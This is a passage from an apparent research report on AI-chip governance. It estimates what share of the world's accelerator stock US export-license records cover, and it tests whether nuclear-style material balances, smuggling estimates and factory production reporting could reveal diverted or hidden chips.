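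The smallest figure for legal sales to China covers only the H20s that Nvidia sold in fiscal 2025. The largest is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That is a little over 1 million H100e, about half of it from Huawei's 2025 output. Most of the rest would be chips such as the H800, H20 and MI308X, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns almost entirely to Chinese buyers.

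The range for other countries is wide because the published shares don't separate countries where exporters needed a license, such as Saudi Arabia, from those where they didn't, such as Germany. The smallest figure covers only the $11.4 billion of GPUs that Malaysia bought from Taiwan in 2024 and early 2025, converted at the price of H100s in complete servers. The largest is the whole 18% of the stock outside the United States and China, which would be correct only if no exporter had needed a license for any of it.

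Subtracting the smallest figures gives a ceiling of 11.6 million H100e, or 26% of the stock. Subtracting the largest would leave 2.2 million, or 5%. Smuggled chips have no license record either, but some passed through Malaysia, so removing them separately could subtract them twice. At the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, removing them would lower the ceiling by less than one percentage point.

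The true share is probably far below the 26% ceiling, because the ceiling counts nearly every accelerator in Europe and Japan as a licensed export. Epoch AI's import explorer estimates shares for individual countries, and sorting those countries by license requirement could lower the ceiling a great deal. Using a different estimate of the US share would change it less. The ceiling would rise to 29% with the Federal Reserve's tally of known supercomputers, which puts the US at 69%, and fall to 23% with the figure of about 75% from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

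### A floor from known deliveries

The best public evidence of deliveries is AsiaOne's report that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the October quarter. At plausible prices, that is 38,400 to 96,000 H200s. The lower figure is 0.09% of the world stock.

Even that floor assumes the chips were H200s. If all the revenue had come from H20s at $15,000 each, Nvidia would have sold 160,000 chips, but they would amount to only 24,000 H100e, or 0.05% of the stock. Licensed H20 sales from 2025 hardly change the result. Nvidia sold about $50 million of them in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, and at the same price that adds 500 H100e.

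The floor may not rise soon. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast for the current quarter. Nvidia also forecast zero in August, as described in Stan (2026), *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, but went on to record the $2.4 billion. Unlike then, Nvidia has now stopped shipping.

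The licensed chips' share of Nvidia's revenue overstates their share of the computing capacity sold. They accounted for about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter, but only 0.4% to 1.0% of the computing capacity that all designers sold, if sales grew at Epoch AI's estimated rate. The capacity share is smaller because Nvidia is only one of those designers and because its older chips provide less computing power per dollar.

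### Approved but not shipped

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS license records for December 2025 through May 2026, giving outsiders a rare look at the authorized quantities. Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS approved 879,868, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, as listed in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

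EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped," so they are not evidence of delivery. If Nvidia's October-quarter sales all came under these licenses, its Chinese customers had bought only 4% to 11% of the approved chips.

The requests are an even worse guide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule caps a company's exports of a product to China at half of its US shipments of that product. Nvidia had shipped about 4.0 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. Even if every one had been an H200 for a US customer, the cap would have been about 2.0 million, and AMD sells far too few accelerators to make up the rest. Many of the 3.4 million chips requested must therefore have been in overlapping requests or in requests that BIS couldn't grant in full.

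The approvals are still useful for a middle estimate. The rule limits each chip to the performance of 1.33 H100s, so the 879,868 approved chips amount to at most 1.17 million H100e.

The Gulf approvals are about as large. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports another license, worth tens of billions of dollars, for data centers that American companies run in the UAE. That license was the first stage of a May 2025 agreement that lets the UAE buy up to 500,000 chips a year.

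At 2.5 H100e per chip, one year of the UAE's quota comes to 1.25 million H100e and Humain's allowance to 0.09 million. Adding the approvals for China brings the total to about 2.5 million H100e, assuming that G42's allowance counts toward the UAE's quota of 500,000 chips.

| What counts as licensed | H100e | Share of 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: one quarter's sales to China | 38,000 | 0.09% |
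| Those sales plus the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong | 640,000 | 1.4% |
| Public approvals for China, one year of the UAE's quota and Humain's allowance, all in full | 2.5 million | 5.6% |
| Ceiling: every export not shown to be license-free | 11.6 million | 26% |

Only the first and last rows are limits. The second row is correct if the Hong Kong chips left the United States under license and were not part of the $2.4 billion. They would fit within the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved, but that doesn't confirm the figure, because many smaller numbers would fit too.

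The third row could be too low, because it counts only one year of the UAE's quota and leaves out approvals for China since May and confidential licenses for countries such as Vietnam. It is more likely to be too high, because exporters may never ship all the chips it counts, and some of the UAE's will arrive without a license. Since July 10, 2026, approved organizations in the UAE have been able to receive advanced accelerators license-free (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). They include G42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The licensed share therefore includes a chip that Amazon's UAE operation received under license in June but excludes an identical one that arrived license-free in August. G42's exemption expires if it hasn't become a US company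 by April 10, 2027, so its chips could appear in license records again.

Exports to countries other than China account for most of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. About 7.8 million of the 11.6 million H100e are in those countries, and public data doesn't show how many of them needed a license. The other 3.8 million are in China, and most of those can't be licensed chips unless BIS has approved far more since May than in the previous six months.

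### Which number most needs improving

When the errors in the two quantities are independent and fairly small, they combine like this:

relative error of share ≈ √(error in licensed chips² + error in stock²)

A licensed count that is 1% too high makes the share 1% too high, and a stock that is 1% too high makes the share about 1% too low. Independent errors sometimes add up and sometimes cancel, so the typical percentage error in the share is about the square root of the sum of their squares.

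Suppose BIS's files showed 1 million licensed H100e, give or take 30%, and the stock was 45 million, give or take 10%. The share would be 2.2%. Its relative error would be √(0.30² + 0.10²), or about 32%, so the share would be between 1.5% and 2.9%.

| Error in licensed chips | Error in stock | Error in share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 32% |
| 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 15% | 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 25% | 39% |

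Better license data would improve the estimate of the share much more than further refining the estimate of the world stock would. Halving the error in the licensed count nearly halves the error in the share, while halving the error in the stock barely reduces it.

The stock estimate may be off by more than 10%. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. Those intervals are mainly for single products and quarters, so some of the errors should cancel in the total. But correcting the known omissions alone could raise the end-2025 stock by about 25%. Even if the stock were off by that much, as in the last row, the licensed count would still be the larger source of error.

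The two errors also aren't fully independent. Outsiders estimate both Nvidia's licensed sales and much of the world stock by dividing revenue by an assumed price. If the assumed prices are too high in both estimates, both counts are too low, and the errors partly cancel in the share. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined error in the example falls from 32% to √(0.30² + 0.10² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.10), or 26%. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about comparing two companies' Nvidia chips, because both estimates depend on the same uncertain Nvidia total.

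For now, the formula is mainly useful for setting priorities, because the public lower and upper bounds on licensed chips differ by a factor of about 300. That range is too wide to express as a percentage error.

### Leaving out the United States and China

With most of the stock in the United States, the world share is bound to be small even if BIS has a perfect record of every export it controls. A narrower calculation leaves out both the United States and China:

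licensed share elsewhere = licensed deliveries to other countries ÷ stock in other countries

The numerator also excludes the H200s sent to China. Epoch AI's customs shares leave 18% of the stock, or 8.1 million H100e, for other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* leaves about 10%, or 4.5 million H100e, so the table uses both estimates.

| Licensed chips in other countries | H100e | Share of 8.1 million | Share of 4.5 million |
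|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: deliveries confirmed by the Gulf announcements | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| G42's and Humain's allowances, in full | 175,000 | 2% | 4% |
| One year of the UAE's quota and Humain's allowance, in full | 1.34 million | 17% | 30% |
| Ceiling: everything except Malaysia's recorded purchases | 7.8 or 4.2 million | 96% | 93% |

The lower bound is zero because the Commerce Department announced how many chips the Gulf companies could buy, not how many had arrived. On public evidence, this range is even less informative than the one for the world. But the middle rows show that the license files could contribute much more here, because the same Gulf chips that make up 3% of the world stock could be 17% to 30% of the stock outside the two largest countries.

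The denominator should depend on what the person using the share wants to know:

| Denominator | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| World stock | How much of the world's computing power could an inspector find in US license files? |
| Stock outside the US and China | How much of the computing power in other countries arrived with a named buyer on file at BIS? |
| Stock in China | How much of China's computing power did the US government approve? |

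The first question matters for an agreement to limit AI development. The answer is probably a few percent at most, so inspectors would have to count most chips some other way. The second question is more relevant to export enforcement, because smugglers usually buy chips in countries where they are legal. BIS's coverage there should improve for new chips now that Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries require licenses, although the UAE exemption reduces it.

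If China holds 10% of the world stock, it has 4.5 million H100e. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales would be 1% to 2% of that, and adding the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would raise the share to about 14%.

### What BIS could calculate from its full files

BIS could replace the minimum estimate with an actual count by matching shipment reports to licenses. Officials would soon know whether the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were licensed exports. If they were, the share of the world's stock that license records cover could rise from about 0.1% to 1.4%. Officials could also count deliveries to the Gulf, Vietnam and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, though less reliably for chips shipped directly from Taiwan.

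Converting to H100e would be easier too, because officials could divide the total processing performance given in each application under the H200 policy by the H100's 15,800, without guessing which chips were in a shipment. BIS could also use the lists of remote users in the same applications to estimate how many licensed chips serve foreign customers, which outsiders can't do from customs data.

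With a complete count of licensed chips, most of the error in the share would come from the estimate of the stock. If BIS knew the licensed total to within 5% and the stock to within 10%, the share would be accurate to within about 11%, compared with 32% in the earlier example.

However, BIS could not calculate the world stock from its own records, because they leave out most chips installed in the United States. Google's TPUs are a large part of what is missing. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world stock. Google needs no export license for the TPUs it installs in the United States.

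## Whether the comparison can reveal diverted or hidden chips

Most accelerators never needed a license, so the licensed share would be low even if every buyer obeyed the rules. A share of a few percent therefore doesn't mean that the rest were smuggled, and smuggling could double without changing the share.

Diverted chips can show up only in the remainder after every legal category is subtracted from the estimated stock. Errors in the stock estimate or in the figure for any category also end up in that remainder. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with plutonium and have a standard test for it.

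### The test from nuclear safeguards

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a running account of its material and periodically measures what is actually there. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF). The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the formula:

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

If the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. If the plant handles material in bulk, such as powder or liquid, measurement errors make a nonzero MUF normal. Inspectors then compare it with σ, the standard error of the whole balance:

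test value = MUF ÷ σ

When the errors are independent, σ is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in each term.

AI chips can be counted individually, so the records for a single data center should match its inventory exactly. But nobody has counted the world's stock. Analysts estimate it from revenue and prices, so the total has a margin of error, as does a measurement of plutonium dissolved in a tank.

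Inspectors also have to decide how large a test value should trigger an alarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, aims for a 90% chance of detection with a 5% rate of false alarms, according to *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021). If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the alarm at 1.645σ. For the test to exceed that level 90% of the time, the missing amount has to be another 1.282σ larger:

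smallest detectable amount = (1.645 + 1.282) × σ ≈ 2.93σ

The IAEA's goals also specify an amount of nuclear material to detect, called the "significant quantity." The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines it as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* revisits Marvin Miller's argument that the IAEA can't meet its detection goals at plants that process a lot of plutonium. The measurement error grows with the amount processed, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. For example, if a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, that error is 80 kg, or ten significant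 quantities.

### What a 5% error hides

If the standard error of the world balance is 5% of the end-2025 stock of 20 million H100e, it equals 1 million H100e. The alarm threshold is then about 1.6 million H100e, and the smallest detectable amount is about 2.9 million.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table shows how often the test would raise an alarm if those amounts were missing.

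| Missing chips | H100e | Standard errors | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Epoch AI's low estimate | 290,000 | 0.29 | 9% |
| Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 0.66 | 16% |
| Epoch AI's high estimate | 1.6 million | 1.6 | 48% |
| Smallest detectable amount | 2.9 million | 2.93 | 90% |

The test would miss the median amount five times out of six and the high estimate about half the time. To detect the median reliably, analysts would have to reduce the standard error to about 225,000 H100e, or 1.1% of the stock.

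The result for 2024 alone is similar. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled that year, or roughly 103,000 H100e in Epoch AI's comparison. The stock tripled in 2025, so it was about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. If the estimate of that stock has a 5% standard error, CNAS's median equals 0.3 standard errors, and the chance of an alarm is 9%.

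Even a 5% error is optimistic, because the standard error has to cover the subtracted categories as well as the stock. If the stock and the US part of it (14.4 million H100e by Epoch AI's customs estimate) have independent errors of 5% each, the combined error is 1.23 million H100e and the smallest detectable amount rises to 3.6 million. Correcting the known omissions from the sales data could also raise the stock estimate by about a quarter.

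Epoch AI double-counted Oracle's chips, which created a false remainder of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the extra chips were in the "Other" owners category, where an analyst would start looking for unexplained chips. The error was around 1 million H100e, which is more than the median estimate for all chip smuggling into China.

More basically, smuggled chips may not create a remainder. If someone moves chips from Malaysia to China after a legal import, sales and customs records still place them in Malaysia, so the remainder is zero. The chips become a remainder only when someone counts the chips in the Malaysian data center and finds them missing. Nuclear inspectors rely on such a physical inventory, but nobody has one for the world's AI chips. With current data, the world balance could miss any amount of such smuggling, however small the balance's standard error.

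### How analysts estimated the smuggling

The smuggling estimates come from court cases and news reports. Epoch AI lists 12 diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up 89% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e. In the other, according to news reports, Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented servers to Alibaba, had fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. The difference is about 111,000 H100e. Most of the allegations on the list remain unproven.

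The model discounts the alleged amounts and then scales them up for cases nobody has found:

smuggled = alleged amount × share that is true and reached China ÷ share detected

Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Super Micro hardware, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Taking three-quarters of the first and half of the second, plus all the smaller cases, gives 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median discount for inaccurate reporting is 20%, which leaves 153,000. The answer then depends on the detection rate:

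| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |

This simplified version gives a result close to that of the full diversion model, which has a median of 530,000 H100e and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI set the median detection rate at 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

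A second model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds chips that end users import without a vendor. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, give about 118,000 chips. If vendors handle 82% of the trade, the total is about 143,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, this model's median is 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI blends the two models to get its estimate of 660,000.

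Epoch AI's estimate of 143,000 is very close to CNAS's median, but Epoch AI borrowed the vendor method from CNAS. CNAS extrapolated from known cases and gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. ChinaTalk's cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100e also starts from CNAS's figure for 2024. The three estimates therefore support one another much less than three separate investigations would.

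CNAS also used a method that doesn't depend on these models. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

An accurate material balance could determine how much smuggling goes unnoticed without an estimate of the detection rate. It would need a standard error of around 1% and a physical inventory. Until someone has both, the case-based estimates are better evidence, despite their wide ranges.

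### Chips without a named owner

Another way to look for hidden chips is to trace who owns the known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to divide the end-2025 stock by owner:

| Owner | Million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 77.7% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Others | 3.36 | 16.6% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

Koopmanschap and Barten mistakenly describe these figures as numbers of chips, but Epoch AI's ownership data is in H100e. The two units are easy to confuse because the world stock was about 20 million in either one. The difference matters for China because many of its legally acquired chips are H20s and Ascends, which each count as less than one H100e. Its 1.12 million H100e therefore represents considerably more than 1.12 million chips.

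Epoch AI's published breakdown of AI chips by owner stops at the end of 2025. If the world's stock reached 45 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by late October 2026, the breakdown covers less than half of it.

The "others" are mostly ordinary businesses that Epoch AI hasn't estimated individually. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, along with national laboratories, companies that buy their own chips, and government-backed projects. CoreWeave, a publicly traded company that advertises its data centers, alone had 850 MW of data center capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10,000-H100e facility needs about 10 MW. At that rate, CoreWeave could hold around 850,000 H100e, a quarter of the category.

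Knowing who owns chips also doesn't show where they are. Google's ownership of its TPUs is well documented, even where nobody has matched particular TPUs to a building. Satellite images can show a data center whose chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified facilities with 15% of the end-2025 stock. By September 2026, Epoch AI's survey covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Coverage rose because Epoch AI had widened the survey and companies had opened new sites, so the 85% missing from the earlier count was mostly unsurveyed rather than hidden.

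Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100e to its owners. That would leave roughly a million, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The CoreWeave example supports their expectation, but they reached the million by judgment, without tracing the chips. The limit also covers only chips in Epoch AI's total. Nvidia's unsold chips and those of untracked designers could add about 4 million H100e. A named company could also keep some of its chips at an unknown location.

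### Comparison with a frontier cluster

AI has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium, but the largest data centers are one possible benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has 1.11 million H100e and that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 1.02 million. At the end of 2025, the largest site was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 470,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders.

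| | End of 2025 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 20 million H100e | 45 million H100e |
| Standard error at 5% | 1 million | 2.25 million |
| Smallest detectable amount | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Largest known AI data center | 0.47 million | 1.11 million |
| Detectable amount ÷ largest data center | About 6 | About 6 |

At either date, the test would probably have missed a hidden data center as large as the world's largest. The size of the largest data center grew about as fast as the total stock of chips, so the test became no better or worse by this measure.

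A training cluster can also be much smaller than a whole site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes the first cluster there as having about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s, or 278,000 H100e. The smallest amount the test could detect in late October 2026 equals about 24 such clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the largest known fleet of any AI developer at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million H100e. That whole fleet is well below the smallest amount the test could have detected then, which was 2.9 million H100e.

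The gap is especially large for China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e. The capacity of a secret data center of the same size would equal less than 4% of one standard error.

Proposed limits on AI development are lower still. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit computing clusters above a fixed speed. The more permissive sets the limit at 10²⁰ operations per second, the speed of about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rate. The smallest number of missing chips the test could detect is about 130 times that many. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s.

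Satellites can find much smaller sites. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW (about 10,000 H100e) in its sample. It missed the smaller ones, and the researchers assume that nobody tried to conceal the sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centers because a secret cluster wouldn't need a conspicuous new building. It cites an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity, and the power needed for such a cluster will fall each year as chips become more efficient. An accurate chip count would include chips in any building, but the current world balance is too imprecise to provide one.

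### Smaller balances

The method is more promising when the balance covers fewer chips. A 5% error in a total of 20 million H100e is 1 million H100e, but a 5% error in one company's purchases may be only a few thousand chips. The table applies the same test to several balances. All the rows except Megaspeed's include only the error in the total, so they overstate how well the method works.

| Balance | Total | Standard error | Smallest detectable amount |
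|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 20 million H100e | 5% (assumed) | 2.9 million H100e |
| Computing power available to China | 2.8 million H100e | About 33% | 2.7 million H100e |
| Broadcom's TPUs, third quarter of 2026 | 2 million H100e | 5% (assumed) | 290,000 H100e |
| Nvidia's A100s, first quarter of 2022 | 47,000 H100e | About 16% | 22,000 H100e |
| Megaspeed's Nvidia chips | 136,000 chips | 5% in each count (assumed) | 24,000 chips |

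A narrower balance, such as one covering a single chip model in a single quarter, helps only if its percentage error doesn't grow too much. For the A100, Epoch AI's published range implies an error of about 16%. That error is small in absolute terms, but the test could reliably detect missing A100s only if nearly half of the quarter's total were gone. Using a single quarter also adds timing errors.

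The balance for China is the least useful of the narrower ones. ChinaTalk estimates supply at 2.8 million H100e (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A second ChinaTalk analysis adds up the needs of Chinese chatbots, businesses, surveillance systems and training runs, and estimates demand at 2.8 million as well, so the remainder is close to zero.

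That agreement is weak evidence about smuggling. The demand estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. ChinaTalk's two analysts didn't share their numbers with each other until they had finished, but the second acknowledges that both could be wrong and still match by coincidence.

Comparing a single company's imports with the chips found at its sites is far more promising. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves a gap of about 50,000, more than a third of the imports. Even if each count had an independent error of 5%, the standard error of the difference would be about 8,000 chips, a sixth of the gap. Measurement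 error is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, unless one of the counts left out a whole category of chips.

The missing 50,000 chips could have been in a warehouse, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. An inspector can't distinguish these possibilities from smuggling using the balance alone, but can use it to decide which company to question and how many chips to ask it to account for.

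Prosecutors used similar reasoning in the Super Micro indictment. They allege that the company buying the servers "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it ordered. They compared purchases with the space available for them, so they didn't need an estimate of the world stock. BIS had put a hold on shipments to that buyer long before the indictment became public. The prosecution also had other evidence, so the case doesn't show that the comparison would have been enough on its own.

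*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes making such comparisons routine. National authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers, compare them with the clusters that owners declare, and send inspectors to facilities. The false-alarm rate used in nuclear safeguards would be tolerable here, because if authorities tested 100 honest companies, about five would trigger an alarm and inspectors could visit them all.

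Unexplained amounts in component and trade data can also help investigators decide where to look, though less precisely. The unexplained memory in late 2024 could be linked to Chinese stockpiling only because an outside report identified the buyers. The $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade data could help customs officials choose which shipments to open.

Company balances start from a seller's record of what it delivered, so they can't reveal chips that a manufacturer made but never reported selling.

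## Replacing estimates with production records from the factories

An inspector has to start at the factory to catch chips that never appeared in anyone's sales. Only a few companies would need to report for the count to include most new accelerators: TSMC, the three main memory makers, and other packagers such as Amkor, ASE and Intel.

If these companies gave a government their output by model every quarter, analysts could drop most of the assumptions behind the current estimates. They wouldn't need to work out how many wafers TSMC sold from wafer prices, or guess the mix of package sizes to convert CoWoS capacity into a number of chips. A count of good packages would also remove the need to estimate yield.

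### What foundries already report

US regulations require foundries to report a small part of their production data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) created a class of "authorized" chip designers. A foundry that makes advanced chips for one of them must send BIS a quarterly report. The report names the designer and the product and gives the quantity sold, according to BIS's *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators"*.

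However, the rule exempts 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, so the reports leave out nearly all of the world's accelerators. BIS wanted to watch unfamiliar customers, not to measure output. Even newcomers soon drop out of the reports, because a designer that gains authorized status after April 13, 2026 keeps it for only 180 days after applying for approval.

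Ending the exemption would give BIS a quarterly figure for each large designer, on an existing form. But memory makers don't file these reports, and the quantity would not always equal the number of finished accelerators, because a foundry may sell bare dies that another company packages.

### Following a year's chips to the data center

With fuller records, an inspector could follow chips from one company to the next. At each step:

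unexplained chips = chips at the previous step − chips at this step − chips added to inventories − chips scrapped

The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Chips | Drop from previous step | Explained by records | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good packages made | 10,000,000 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Delivered to designers | 9,700,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 still at packagers | 0 |
| Sold by designers | 9,000,000 | 700,000 | 650,000 added to designers' inventories, 48,000 scrapped | 2,000 |
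| Declared at data centers | 8,300,000 | 700,000 | 620,000 in transit or held by server makers and distributors | 80,000 |

"Delivered to designers" includes chips that go straight to a manufacturer the designer has hired, such as Hon Hai. The next row would have shown how many H200s Nvidia had in inventory at the end of 2025, which outsiders know only from press reports.

The 82,000 unexplained chips are less than 1% of the year's output. An estimate of that output with a 5% standard error would be uncertain by 500,000 chips, so it would not reveal them. If the records included serial numbers, the inspector would also know which company last had each missing chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests adding a physical identifier to every chip during production.

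The last row is the hardest to fill in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and data centers' intake records. But distributors usually sell through resellers, many of them small firms abroad, and an auditor may have no access to those firms' books. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks are most practical for direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

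BIS can't fill the gap from its own files, which record cumulative shipments rather than the chips on site today. Its general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs, but BIS does require logs and twice-yearly reports from data centers in its validated end-user program. That requirement could serve as a model.

### Hiding chips in the scrap

Memory makers' delivery records can be used to check the number of packages. Suppose every chip in the example has eight memory stacks, and memory makers report delivering 88 million stacks to packagers. The 10 million good packages used 80 million stacks, 500,000 failed packages used 4 million, and packagers added 3 million to their inventories. That leaves 1 million stacks unexplained, enough for 125,000 more packages. To hide those packages, a packager would need a memory maker, probably in another country, to falsify its records too.

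A packager could avoid that problem by reporting good packages as failures. If 10,125,000 of its 10.5 million packages worked, its true yield would be 96.4%. By reporting 95.2%, it could hide 125,000 chips and its memory account would still balance. At 2.5 H100e each, those chips would total about 312,000 H100e, more than the first training cluster at Colossus 2.

Logic dies leave even more room for this, because far more of them fail. At a 60% yield, a company would have to make 35 million dies to get the 21 million working ones needed for 10.5 million two-die packages. Misstating that yield by one percentage point would hide 350,000 dies.

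An inspector therefore has to see the scrap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would count broken chips as working ones until officials certified their destruction. It would also ban salvaging parts without permission.

### What proposals for AI agreements would require

The draft treaty has some of the strictest production rules. Its technical body would coordinate monitoring of every new AI chip, from the fabrication of the memory and logic dies to installation in a declared facility. Any plant that the authorities couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Countries would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

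*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a factory had the capacity it claimed and wasn't making or distributing chips without authorization. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) also proposes that chipmakers log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger. Inspectors would compare factory records with customs papers and with purchases by large cloud companies.

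Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals of this kind. By their count, six include production tracking and seven include a registry of chip locations.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that new chips are easier to control than hidden existing ones, because few plants can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a chip registry feasible in the near term for the same reason, noting that fewer than two dozen plants made chips on processes below 14 nm in 2023. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production at those plants. Finding hidden chips gets harder as the number of chips that would matter falls, since 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

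If tracking new chips worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A registry would also make it harder to avoid detection by spreading a training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that such a run is less efficient than one in a single cluster, so it needs more chips in total.

### How fast the unrecorded share would shrink

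Suppose factory reporting had begun in late October 2026, when the stock was about 45 million H100e. Every chip made afterward would have a factory report on file, but the existing 45 million H100e would not. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year and nobody retired any chips, the unrecorded share after t years would be:

unrecorded share = 1 ÷ 2.6^t

| Years after reporting begins | World stock | Unrecorded chips | Unrecorded share |
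|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 million H100e | 45 million H100e | 100% |
| 1 | 117 million | 45 million | 38% |
| 2 | 304 million | 45 million | 15% |
| 3 | 791 million | 45 million | 6% |

New chips would provide more computing power than the old ones after about nine months. If the stock only doubled each year, the unrecorded share would still be 25% after two years.

The unrecorded share falls only because factories keep making chips. If an agreement stopped production on the day reporting began, the share would stay at 100%. The draft treaty would let its governing council limit production to replacements and modest growth, in which case the share would fall slowly.

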